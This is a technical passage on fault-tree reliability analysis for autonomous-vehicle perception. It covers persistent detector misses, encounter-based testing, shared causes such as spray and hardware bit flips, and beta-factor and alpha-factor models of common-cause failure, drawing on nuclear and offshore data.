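Engineers who build trackers, the software that follows objects from one image to the next, often have to deal with repeated misses. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call detections at nearby time steps "highly correlated", because whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In their example from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a lidar detector loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again. The detector probably misses the car because it is far away and its black paint absorbs the laser light.

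Motro and Ghosh's tracker calculates the probability that the car exists, which is 0.999 before the misses. If the calculation treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 0.05, three in a row reduce the probability that the car exists to 0.11, and the tracker is close to dropping a car that is still there. If the calculation allows for persistent misses, the probability falls only to 0.875. Allowing for persistence notably improved tracking with all three detectors they tried, which is indirect evidence that real misses persist.

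Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, estimated the dependence from recordings. They replayed nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared the detected objects with the annotated ones. For each zone around the car and each of four levels of visibility, they fitted a Markov chain like the one in the table. The result is a *perception error model*, which replaces the sensors and networks in a simulator and produces misses of realistic duration. For a fault tree, the half-second between annotations is coarse, because the sign detector has to finish within 1.2 seconds. Each chain also averages over all objects in its zone, so it doesn't separate a few cars that the network never detects from the many that it misses occasionally.

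The length of a detection gap can matter more than the share of images in which an object is missed. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulated a car that follows another vehicle and randomly fails to detect it. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and with short gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate. But if the tracker kept losing a pedestrian crossing the road, even briefly, the software could not estimate a walking speed and the car did not brake.

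More recent simulations also find that gaps in detection are dangerous. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, or four or five images at ten per second. This led to a collision in 27.3% of highway runs, because the controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of a junction without traffic lights and found that missed detections were among the errors that significantly raised the odds of a collision. The researchers inserted the errors in both experiments, so the results show what a gap can lead to, not how often real networks produce one.

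Some misses are isolated. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector finds in one image, misses in the next and finds again in the one after. A rule such as 6 out of 12 works well for such misses.

The same difficulty appears in a calculation for road traffic. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues consider a car that approaches a stopped car and looks for it ten times a second with a lidar network. The tracker drops the stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses interrupt the braking long enough to cause a crash, so a crash takes at least 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 frames. In 1,479 test frames from uncrowded scenes, the network missed the car ahead 5.2% of the time, or at most 6.7% after allowing for sampling error. If misses are independent and occur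 at the 6.7% rate, the binomial formula gives a probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for at least 14 misses in 55 frames. Crowded scenes raise the total to about 10⁻⁴.

Salay and colleagues concede that independence is "not valid" for unusual cars, because a network that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Rain, they note, may disturb each frame separately, but a car with a reflective surface stays reflective throughout the approach. If the network never detected 1 stopped car in 1,000, the probability of missing a stopped car in every frame would be at least 10⁻³, ten times their total. A measured miss rate of 5.2% does not rule this out.

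*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) makes a similar simplification by assuming that the distribution of perception outputs depends only on the current environmental condition and the current system state. Such a model can represent repeated misses during a spell of fog, but it can't represent repeated misses of one odd sign in clear weather unless the analyst defines a separate condition for that sign.

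### Counting encounters instead of images

In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) calculate the probability of failure each time a car approaches an obstacle. The car brakes as soon as a single distance estimate falls below a threshold. Since they know little about the dependence between successive estimates, they assume the worst case, in which perception fails in all images or in none. The failure probability is then at most the lowest miss probability of any single image. If there is less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres and this miss probability is below 0.001, the car has less than one collision per 100,000 kilometres, however strongly the estimates depend on each other.

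The bound is safe but strict, because the designer can't count on additional images to lower the failure probability. For the 6-out-of-12 rule, the corresponding bound is 12/7 of the per-image miss rate. The airport network could then miss the sign in at most about 1 image in 8,600, instead of 1 in 10.

Testing whole encounters makes both the optimistic and the pessimistic assumption unnecessary. The tester records complete approaches, runs each one through the entire channel, including the confirmation software, and notes only whether the channel reported the object. The tester then puts the number of failures and the number of approaches into the formulas for estimating a failure probability from trials. This method works however strongly the images within an approach depend on one another.

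For the sign detector, the 3/p rule requires about 15,000 approaches without a failure to support a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, or about 34,500 with 99.9%. Pai's figure for the per-image test, 26,393 images at 99.9% confidence, applies to independent images. Twelve images of the same sign do not count as twelve independent images, so a per-image test that meets this condition needs nearly as many approaches as the direct test.

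The approaches also have to be independent of each other. An airport has a limited number of signs, and 15,000 approaches to the same 300 signs contain much less information about a new airport than 15,000 approaches to different signs. The tester should therefore treat each sign, or even each airport, as one independent sample. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies this principle to nuScenes, whose validation set has 6,019 images from only 150 scenes. Because images within a scene are "strongly correlated", the paper calculates its margins of error by repeatedly drawing 150 scenes at random, with all their images, and recalculating the result.

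In the running example, the camera network's 1 in 1,000 refers to encounters, so it stands if testers counted encounters. Suppose instead that an analyst calculated it from single images, with the 6-out-of-12 rule and a per-image miss rate of 0.16, which does give 0.001 if the misses are independent. If the network in fact misses 1% of obstacles in every image, at the same overall rate, its failure probability per encounter is 0.0107, and

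P(T) ≈ 0.0107 × 0.001 + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵

which is almost six times the original 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the analyst made the same mistake with the lidar network, the top event has a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and this still assumes that the two networks miss independently of each other.

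## Shared causes that can be drawn in the tree

In the running example, the computer fault S is the only event that can disable both channels at once. In a real vehicle, many other events can do so, such as a power failure or bad weather. If analysts can name such a cause and estimate how often it occurs, they can give it its own event in the fault tree. They then need to assume only that the channels' remaining failures are independent, which is much easier to believe.

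### Dependence, common causes and cascades

Two failures are *statistically dependent* if the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other, whatever the reason. Dependence can make joint failure less likely. For example, darkness hampers a camera but not a lidar, which emits its own light, while strong sunlight can add noise to the lidar's measurements. If each channel performs best in conditions that degrade the other, the probability that both miss the same obstacle is lower than the product of their individual miss probabilities.

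ISO 26262 groups two kinds of failure under "dependent failures". In a *common-cause failure*, two or more components fail because of one shared cause. In a *cascading failure*, the failure of one component causes another to fail. The standard uses the term *coupling factor* for the characteristic that links the components. For example, spray from a lorry can make both a camera and a lidar fail, and the coupling factor is that both need light to travel through the same air. A radar beside them would meet the same spray, but radio waves pass through spray much better than light does.

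A real fault can fit more than one of these definitions. When a shared power supply fails, both channels fail, which is a common-cause failure of the channels. An engineer who counts the supply as a component could equally call it a cascade from the supply to each channel. The tree is the same either way, because the supply failure appears in both branches under one name, just like S.

A memory error that corrupts a network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is a cascade from hardware to software. Kölbl and Leue (2018), in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, model two kinds of computer fault. A breakdown stops every program on the computer, while a flipped bit leaves the computer running but passes an error to a program. A flipped bit in the camera network's weights doesn't change the lidar network's weights, so this event belongs only in the camera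 branch, even if both networks share a memory chip. A breakdown of the whole chip belongs in both branches.

Mud on a camera lens degrades the network's input even though the camera is working correctly. The network doesn't perform well enough on muddy images, so the mud is a triggering condition for a performance insufficiency. A crack in the lens can degrade the image similarly, but it is a hardware fault. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify such cases by root cause and place the mud under ISO 21448 and the crack under ISO 26262. In the tree, the crack belongs only to the camera branch, and so does the mud unless the same splash also covers the lidar's window.

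A camera or its data link can also freeze and keep delivering the last good image. Hu (2020), in *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*, reports this fault from development work at General Motors. The network may process the frozen image correctly and still miss an obstacle that appeared after it was taken. A rule such as 6 out of 12 gives no protection, because all twelve images may be the same one. Hu detects the fault from the mean squared difference between successive images. A frozen camera causes a cascade within one channel, but a frozen data switch that serves both sensors is a common cause.

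Calibration shifts are the hardest common causes to notice. Suppose a blow bends the roof rack that carries both sensors. Both networks still detect a pedestrian who is on the road but place the pedestrian on the pavement, so the vehicle does not brake. Each sensor appears to work, and their outputs agree because the sensors moved together.

How long such a hidden fault goes undetected matters as much as how often it occurs. Suppose a blow of this kind happens once in a million hours and the workshop finds the damage after 100 hours. The vehicle then meets 1 obstacle in 10,000 with a bent rack. If it fails to detect all of these obstacles, the probability of the top event rises from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁴. A monitor that detects the shift and stops the vehicle within six minutes would cut the bent rack's contribution to 10⁻⁷. The monitor would have to compare the sensor readings with a reference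 that doesn't depend on the rack, such as a map.

### Where redundancy stops helping

In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues published a catalogue of camera, lidar and radar faults, grouped by origin as hardware, environmental, calibration, software or "synergistic". Software faults are those in the program inside the sensor, not in the detection network that receives its data. Synergistic faults are combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which scatters the light.

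Vehicles often merge the data from several sensors, a step known as *fusion*. According to Possenti and colleagues, fusion algorithms often assume that the sensors degrade independently. They consider this reasonable for an isolated environmental condition, such as low sun that blinds the camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. They expect it to break down in three of the five categories:

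- Software faults corrupt or delay the data before fusion takes place.
- Calibration faults shift positions, and giving one sensor more weight than another does not correct the shift.
- Synergistic faults can look like ordinary clutter in the scene, so a monitor designed for single faults may overlook them.

This argument is based on the catalogue, not on measurements. Possenti and colleagues also released 94 software routines that add the symptoms of these faults to recorded sensor data, but they show only example pictures of the results and did not test a detector on them. They have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, and they advise against treating the toolkit's results as quantitative safety figures.

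The argument is strongest for vehicles that fuse the sensor data before detecting anything. In the running example, each channel detects obstacles on its own, so a software fault inside the camera leaves the lidar channel working. Weather may be a bigger problem than the argument implies. The same catalogue lists rain, snow and airborne dust as affecting all three types of sensor, while redundancy helps against low sun because it blinds only one of them.

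### From a hardware error to a missed obstacle

To include a cascade from the computer to the network, the analyst needs the probability that the hardware error is present and the probability that the network then misses the obstacle. Service records can supply the first probability. Researchers estimate the second by *fault injection*, changing bits in a working network and comparing its output before and after.

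Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, did this with three widely used detectors, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, on 1,000 images from each dataset. They injected 50,000 random errors, each of which flipped one bit in a weight or an intermediate result while the network processed an image. They counted a silent corruption when the number of missed or false objects changed but the calculation produced no invalid value that software could catch. Errors in intermediate results caused silent corruption in 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and errors in weights did so in 1.5% to 4.2%.

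Most bit flips are harmless because they barely change the stored number. Almost all the damage comes from flips in the highest bits of the exponent, which set the number's order of magnitude. In images where the detections changed, YOLOv3 reported dozens or hundreds of objects that did not exist. Faster R-CNN reported no false objects but missed an average of 10% to 33% of the objects it had detected before.

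For Faster R-CNN, a flipped bit in a weight changed 1.5% to 1.8% of images, and these lost 10% to 30% of their detections. A flipped bit therefore hides a given object in between 1 in 700 and 1 in 200 images. If the camera network has a flipped bit in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, this adds only 5 × 10⁻⁸ to its miss probability of 10⁻³, even at the higher rate, and the lidar network would still have to miss the same obstacle. Single flipped bits are negligible here compared with the misses of a network on fault-free hardware.

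An error that stays in memory could still defeat a rule that relies on several images. To test this, Qutub and colleagues held each of 1,000 randomly chosen bits at 1 in turn while YOLOv3 processed a 126-image video. They counted an effect as persistent if it lasted for at least 10 of 15 images, or about half a second. Persistent ghost objects occurred with 1.8% of the errors in intermediate results and 3% of those in weights, while persistent misses were much rarer. This is reassuring for the top event "no braking", because a ghost object makes the vehicle brake and belongs in the tree for false alarms. But the test did not include Faster R-CNN, the detector that missed objects but produced no ghost objects.

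Some of these effects would not have shown up in the usual accuracy score. When Qutub and colleagues flipped bits in the intermediate results of Faster R-CNN on KITTI images, the detector's average precision, which is pooled over all images, changed by less than 0.1%, but 0.7% of the images lost more than 30% of their correct detections.

Testing with single flipped bits may also be too mild. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours spent simulating the logic gates in a graphics processor, the type of chip that usually runs neural networks. In these simulations, single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors that reached the output.

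Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, compared errors in isolated weights with errors that follow a larger pattern. Munir added random noise to the weights of YOLOP, a network that detects objects, lane markings and the drivable road surface together, in 385 runs per pattern on a city driving video. Errors in isolated weights never pushed object detection outside the set tolerances, but a pattern called "bullet wake" made detections too inconsistent with the intact network's in 22 runs (5.7%). Lane-marking detection was more sensitive, with too little overlap in 12 runs for isolated errors and 73 for bullet wake. The size of the noise did not come from records of real hardware, so 5.7% is not the probability that a real fault affects detection. The difference between the patterns does suggest that tests with isolated errors underestimate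 the effect of faults.

A fault's effect on the vehicle also depends on the manoeuvre. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests of driving software running on a real embedded computer in simulated traffic, with a share of the camera images missing. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the vehicle completed its task.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of images lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
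| Following a vehicle | 99.6 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 94.2 |
| Sharp bend | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 88.8 |
| Overtaking | 97.1 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 |

These are rates of completed manoeuvres, so they cannot be used directly as miss probabilities. But if a tree used a single probability for "images lost, vehicle fails to react", taken from tests of vehicle following, that probability would be far too low for overtaking.

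### Repeated events and inhibit gates

A repeated basic event, such as S in the running example, is the right way to draw a cause that is enough on its own to disable each channel. In spray, the network misses more obstacles than in dry air but still detects most of them, so spray is not such a cause.

For such a cause, analysts use an *inhibit gate*, drawn as a hexagon. Its output occurs if its single input event occurs while a specified condition holds. The NASA handbook treats it as a special case of the AND gate, so the probability of its output is the probability of the condition times the probability of the input event given that condition. The second factor has to come from data recorded under that condition. An analyst who uses the network's average miss probability instead assumes that the condition doesn't affect how often the network misses.

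Spray is only part of what makes the network miss a particular obstacle. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on modelling such failures, includes the missed object itself in the triggering condition for a miss, along with circumstances such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. If the analyst lists only "spray" as the condition, the miss probability has to account for all the omitted factors.

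### Spray in the running example

Suppose that dense spray is present in 0.2% of encounters and raises the camera network's miss probability to 0.2. (This spray is rarer and much denser than in the earlier example of an operating profile.) The network's average miss probability is still 0.001. Encounters in spray contribute

0.002 × 0.2 = 0.0004

so the other 99.8% of encounters contribute the remaining 0.0006.

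Leaving the basic event "camera network misses" at 0.001 and connecting it to a new event "spray" through an OR gate gives 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.003, which is three times too high. This calculation counts every encounter in spray as a miss, although the network detects four out of five obstacles there. It also counts the misses in spray twice, because the average of 0.001 already includes them.

The correct tree splits the old basic event into misses with and without spray. If spray affects the lidar network in the same way, the tree becomes

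```
T  Obstacle present, no braking
└── AND
    ├── Camera channel reports nothing
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── C₀  camera network misses, no spray      0.0006
    │       ├── INHIBIT, condition W: spray              0.002
    │       │   └── C₁  camera network misses in spray   0.2
    │       └── S   shared computer fault                1 in 1,000,000
    └── Lidar channel reports nothing
        └── OR
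            ├── L₀  lidar network misses, no spray       0.0006
            ├── INHIBIT, condition W: spray              0.002
            │   └── L₁  lidar network misses in spray    0.2
            └── S   shared computer fault                1 in 1,000,000
```

The camera branch without S still adds up to 0.0006 + 0.0004 = 0.001, so nothing has changed for a single channel. The difference appears at the AND gate. W occurs in both branches, and since W·W = W, the minimal cut sets are

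T = C₀·L₀ + W·C₁·L₁ + S

Mixed terms such as C₀·W·L₁ drop out because an encounter cannot be both with and without spray. The probability is

P(T) ≈ 0.0006² + 0.002 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 8.1 × 10⁻⁵

The probability that both networks miss the obstacle is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, eighty times the 10⁻⁶ for independent misses. The top event is about forty times as likely as before. With two obstacles a day, the hazard rate is 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly 70 times the target of 10⁻⁷. Tested separately, each network would still miss 1 obstacle in 1,000.

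The result depends heavily on how the analyst draws the spray:

| Spray in the tree | Probability of the top event |
|---|---|
| Not drawn, average miss probabilities only | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inhibit gates, but spray has a different name in each branch | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Inhibit gates, with one spray event for both branches | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Repeated basic event that disables each channel by itself | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |

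With two different names, the two spray events do not merge, and all the work of splitting the misses is wasted.

A general formula shows when a shared condition matters. Let w be the probability of the condition, c₁ and c₀ the camera network's miss probabilities with and without it, and l₁ and l₀ those of the lidar network. Then

P(both miss) = P(C) × P(L) + w(1 − w)(c₁ − c₀)(l₁ − l₀)

The last term is the error in the simple product. It is zero if the condition affects only one network, and negative if the condition hurts one and helps the other, as darkness may. In the example it is 7.9 × 10⁻⁵. If spray raised the lidar network's miss probability only to 0.01 and the average stayed the same, the probability that both networks miss would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁶.

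The calculation still contains an assumption of independence, although a weaker one. It assumes *conditional independence*, which here means that within spray, and also outside it, a miss by one network does not make a miss by the other more likely. Spray varies, however. Suppose that in half of the encounters with spray it is thick and each network misses 0.4 of the obstacles, while in the other half it is thin and they miss almost none. The average in spray is still 0.2, but both now miss with a probability of

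0.001 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁴

which is twice as high. The analyst can split the condition into thick and thin spray, but a tree with many interacting conditions soon becomes unwieldy, and a Bayesian network suits them better.

### Deficiency trees and common causes in software tools

Several researchers have extended fault trees or built tools to model such causes. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller, 2023) presents the component fault and deficiency tree, a method from Siemens. It builds on component fault trees, in which each component has its own small tree with incoming and outgoing failures. Analysts connect these trees to match the connections between the components, so different experts can write them and reuse them in other projects.

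Zeller adds an event type called the *deficiency*, which combines a weakness of a component with the triggering conditions that expose it. "Camera network misses pedestrians in spray" would be one deficiency. Hardware failures and performance insufficiencies can then appear in the same tree and the same minimal cut sets. Zeller tried the method on a small rover that brakes for obstacles, using ultrasonic sensors and a camera with a neural network for detecting pedestrians. The analysis was purely qualitative. It identified which combinations of failures and deficiencies could cause each of two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and where protection was missing.

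Zeller says that no approach for quantifying deficiencies was available yet and suggests Bayesian networks as one possibility. The spray example shows one difficulty. If "camera network misses in spray" and "lidar network misses in spray" are two separate deficiencies, each with a probability of 0.0004, their product is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The correct figure is 8 × 10⁻⁵, 500 times as high, because the same spray affects both networks. Zeller concedes that it is sometimes better to model the weakness and the triggering condition as separate elements. Redundant channels with a common trigger require this separation.

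Other tools generate the fault tree from a model of the system. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes one that can include common causes. The analyst names a cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine, and lists the faults it may trigger. These faults can occur simultaneously or as a cascade with set time limits. The cause has its own probability, and the program includes it in the tree and in the calculation for the top event. The program treats faults not listed under a common cause as independent.

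This works for an engine burst or a power failure, which disables the listed components. A condition that only makes a miss more likely needs the same split into conditional events as in the spray tree.

QuantUM, the tool that Kölbl and Leue extended, starts from a diagram of which programs run on which computers. It finds the sequences of events that lead to a hazard and displays them as a fault tree. Engineers can move a program to another computer in the diagram and repeat the analysis. But Kölbl and Leue do not address the non-linear behaviour of neural networks. QuantUM can show that a hardware error may reach the camera network, but engineers still need fault injection to find out how often the network then misses an obstacle.

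### Searching for shared causes

Part 9 of ISO 26262 describes a *dependent failure analysis*, which analysts can use to identify shared causes before adding them to the tree. They start where the safety argument relies on independence, which in a fault tree means the AND gates and the cut sets with more than one member. For each one, they work through a list of coupling factors, such as shared resources, shared input data, communication links, identical components and insufficient protection against the environment. If they find a plausible common cause or cascade, the designers either change the design or justify accepting the remaining risk.

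The aviation guideline ARP4761A contains a similar procedure, the *common mode analysis*. It uses checklists covering design, manufacturing, installation, maintenance and the environment to test whether events that the safety assessment treats as independent really are. Separate analyses deal with equipment installed in the same zone of the aircraft and with outside threats such as bird strikes.

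ISO 21448 suggests its own methods for performance insufficiencies. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies some of them to software that plans a vehicle's path. The methods it applies include analysing common triggering conditions, functional dependencies and redundancy in the architecture.

For the cut set C·L of the running example, such a search would quickly reveal the power supply, the roof rack, the data switch and the weather as shared causes. A longer search might add a washer system that cleans both sensors from one tank, or a software library that prepares the data for both networks. Identifying each cause helps even without an estimate of its probability, because adding a second washer tank, for example, often costs less than estimating how often the first one runs dry.

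The search covers only causes that somebody has named, and the test results of the individual channels give little warning of the others. Suppose that some unknown condition, perhaps low sun on a wet road after roadworks, is present in 1 encounter in 10,000, and that each network then misses half of the obstacles. The condition accounts for 0.00005 of each network's miss probability of 0.001, or one miss in twenty, which nobody would notice in a test of one channel. But both networks miss together with a probability of

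0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

which is more than twelve times the original result for the whole tree. Because no checklist can exclude such a condition, engineers often add a numerical allowance for causes that nobody has named.

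## The beta factor and related allowances for unnamed causes

In a nuclear plant, a wrong lubricant or a badly written maintenance procedure can disable two redundant pumps together. To allow for such causes without naming each one, Karl Fleming proposed a method in 1975 that assumes a fixed fraction of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the redundant components at once. This fraction is the *beta factor*, β. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta-factor model is still the default model of common causes in standards such as IEC 61508.

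### Splitting the miss probability

Let p be the probability that one component fails. The model splits it into a shared part and an independent part:

p = βp + (1 − β)p

The shared part becomes a basic event of its own. It disables every channel, so it belongs above the AND gate. For the two networks of the running example, the tree is

```
Both networks miss
└── OR
    ├── B  shared miss, cause not named          β × 0.001
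    └── AND
        ├── C′  camera network misses alone      (1 − β) × 0.001
        └── L′  lidar network misses alone       (1 − β) × 0.001
```

The minimal cut sets are {B} and {C′, L′}, so

P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 5%, this is 0.00005 + 0.00095², or about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. The top-event probability in the table also includes the shared computer fault S, and the hazard rate is based on an assumed two obstacles a day.

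| β | Both networks miss | Top event | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1% to 10% as the usual range of the beta factor for well-designed redundant equipment. It treats 5% as a realistic case, 20% as a case of poor separation and 50% as a stress test. Values above the usual range arise when the components share their environment, design or maintenance, and two networks on one vehicle always share the road and the weather.

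The shared part of the failure probability, βp, exceeds the independent part, roughly p², once β is greater than about p. For networks that miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, that happens at a β of only 0.1%. When β is much higher than that, the shared part accounts for nearly all of the probability that both networks miss. If developers make each network ten times less likely to miss an obstacle and β stays the same, p² falls by a factor of 100, but βp falls only by a factor of 10. However good the networks are, adding the second one reduces the probability of a miss by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 20 when β is 5%.

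The beta factor lowers the miss rate a designer can allow for each network. At two obstacles a day, a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ undetected obstacles per encounter. Ignoring computer failures, each of two networks could miss about 1 obstacle in 900 if they failed independently, but only 1 in 42,000 with a β of 5%.

The allowance is meant for causes that the analyst has not drawn in the tree. In the previous section's tree, dense spray makes both networks miss with a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁵, the same as a β of 8% would give. An analyst who draws the spray and then applies a β derived from all joint misses counts the spray twice, so the β should cover only the remaining misses. Each network's misses outside spray amount to 0.0006 of all obstacles, so a β of 5% adds 3 × 10⁻⁵ to the 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ already in the tree.

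The US reactor statistics follow the same rule. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) excludes joint failures that the reactor models already represent explicitly and failures that spread from equipment outside the component. By that standard, the shared computer remains a separate event S and is not counted in β.

### Three or more channels

The beta-factor model becomes crude when there are many channels. The freight train described earlier has six, each missing 0.04 of all obstacles, and simple multiplication gave 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour. A β of 5% across all six gives

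2/24 × 0.05 × 0.04 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

which is half a million times as high and about 1,700 times the target. Part of that increase comes from the model itself. It has no shared cause that disables two or three channels and spares the rest, so every channel after the second earns almost no credit.

The *multiple Greek letter model* adds a parameter for each further component. β becomes the probability that a failed component shares the cause of its failure with at least one other. γ is the probability that a cause which has disabled at least two components disables a third as well, again seen from one of the failed components. For a group of three,

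Q₁ = (1 − β)p, the probability that one particular component fails alone

Q₂ = ½ × β(1 − γ)p, the probability that a shared cause disables one particular pair

Q₃ = βγp, the probability that a shared cause disables all three

The factor of ½ is there because each component belongs to two pairs. A fourth component would need another letter, δ.

Suppose the vehicle gets a radar channel whose network also misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and β is 0.042 and γ is 0.33. Then Q₃ is 0.042 × 0.33 × 0.001, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The other ways to lose all three channels, such as a shared miss by two networks and a separate miss by the third, add less than 10⁻⁷. If the three channels failed independently, the probability of losing all of them would be 10⁻⁹.

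These letters are awkward to estimate, because they refer to failed components while maintenance records list events. Mosleh and Siu's *alpha-factor model*, from 1987, starts from the events. If the records contain n₁ failures of a single component, n₂ joint failures of exactly two, and so on up to the group size m, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

An analyst can convert these fractions into the probability that a shared cause disables k particular components:

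Qₖ = k × αₖ × p / (C(m − 1, k − 1) × αₜ), where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ

The β and γ of the radar example come from such a conversion. Ma and Kvarfordt's generic values for a group of three are α₁ = 0.981, α₂ = 0.0144 and α₃ = 0.0047. Their generic α₂ for a pair is 0.0205, and the same formula turns this into

β = 2α₂ / (α₁ + 2α₂) ≈ 0.04

The beta factor is about twice α₂ because each joint failure adds two failed components to the count. The US tables set β equal to α₂, which suits plants that test redundant components at different times, but an obstacle tests all channels at once. With these values, the probability that two networks miss together is 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, and adding the radar lowers it only to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. If the channels failed independently, the radar would lower the probability by a factor of 1,000 instead of 3.

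*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) argues that the alpha-factor model has the advantage of separating knowledge about how often a component fails from knowledge about how often it fails together with others. Analysts usually have a lot of the first and very little of the second. This fits perception channels well, since developers test each network extensively on its own.

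In these standard forms, all three models treat the members of a group as interchangeable, which a camera, a lidar and a radar are not. Spray hampers the camera and lidar much more than the radar, so the camera and lidar networks probably share more misses with each other than either shares with the radar network. Using one α₂ for all three pairs would hide this difference.

### Where the published values come from

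The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out the procedures in two guides, NUREG/CR-4780 (1988) and NUREG/CR-5485 (1998). Idaho National Laboratory maintains the commission's database of joint failures at American reactors. Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates use the records from 2006 to 2020 and cover component types including pumps, valves, strainers, diesel generators, circuit breakers and batteries.

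Their figure for motor-driven pumps that fail to start shows how few events lie behind such a number. The estimate begins with a prior based on all component types, which for a pair of pumps carries as much weight as 0.47 joint failures and 22.4 single ones. The pump records contain four common-cause events in fifteen years. After adjustments for group size and for pumps that were only degraded, these count as 1.35 joint failures, against 144.9 single ones. The updated mean is

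α₂ = (0.47 + 1.35) / (22.9 + 146.3) ≈ 0.011

with a 90% interval from 0.0017 to 0.026, so the upper end is fifteen times the lower. For the turbine-driven pumps of the auxiliary feedwater system, the records contain no joint failure and at most one single failure. The published value is therefore the prior, or very nearly so.

Values also differ widely between components. The highest α₂, 0.153, is for the travelling screens that keep debris out of the cooling water, when extreme environmental conditions clog them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, split the failures by cause and found that the priors for environmental causes are two to three times the generic ones. For the pumps above, α₂ rises from 0.011 to 0.035 when the cause is environmental. Screens clogged by river debris are perhaps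 the closest analogue in the reactor data to a network that misses obstacles because of spray in the air.

The database also contains few recent events, with 13 common-cause events for 2017 to 2020 compared with 164 for 1997 to 2001. The decline is good for reactors, but Ma and colleagues count it among the biggest problems for future estimates and think a new method may be necessary. They plan to base the next update on data from 2011 to 2025.

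For a long time, oil and gas companies took their beta factors from the nuclear industry or from expert judgement. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) checked these values against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations.

| Equipment | Undetected dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Earlier β | Suggested β |
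|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The suggested values are two to four times the earlier ones. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had an excessive share. So even for valves and smoke detectors, a beta factor taken from elsewhere was much too low, and a single average fitted individual sites badly.

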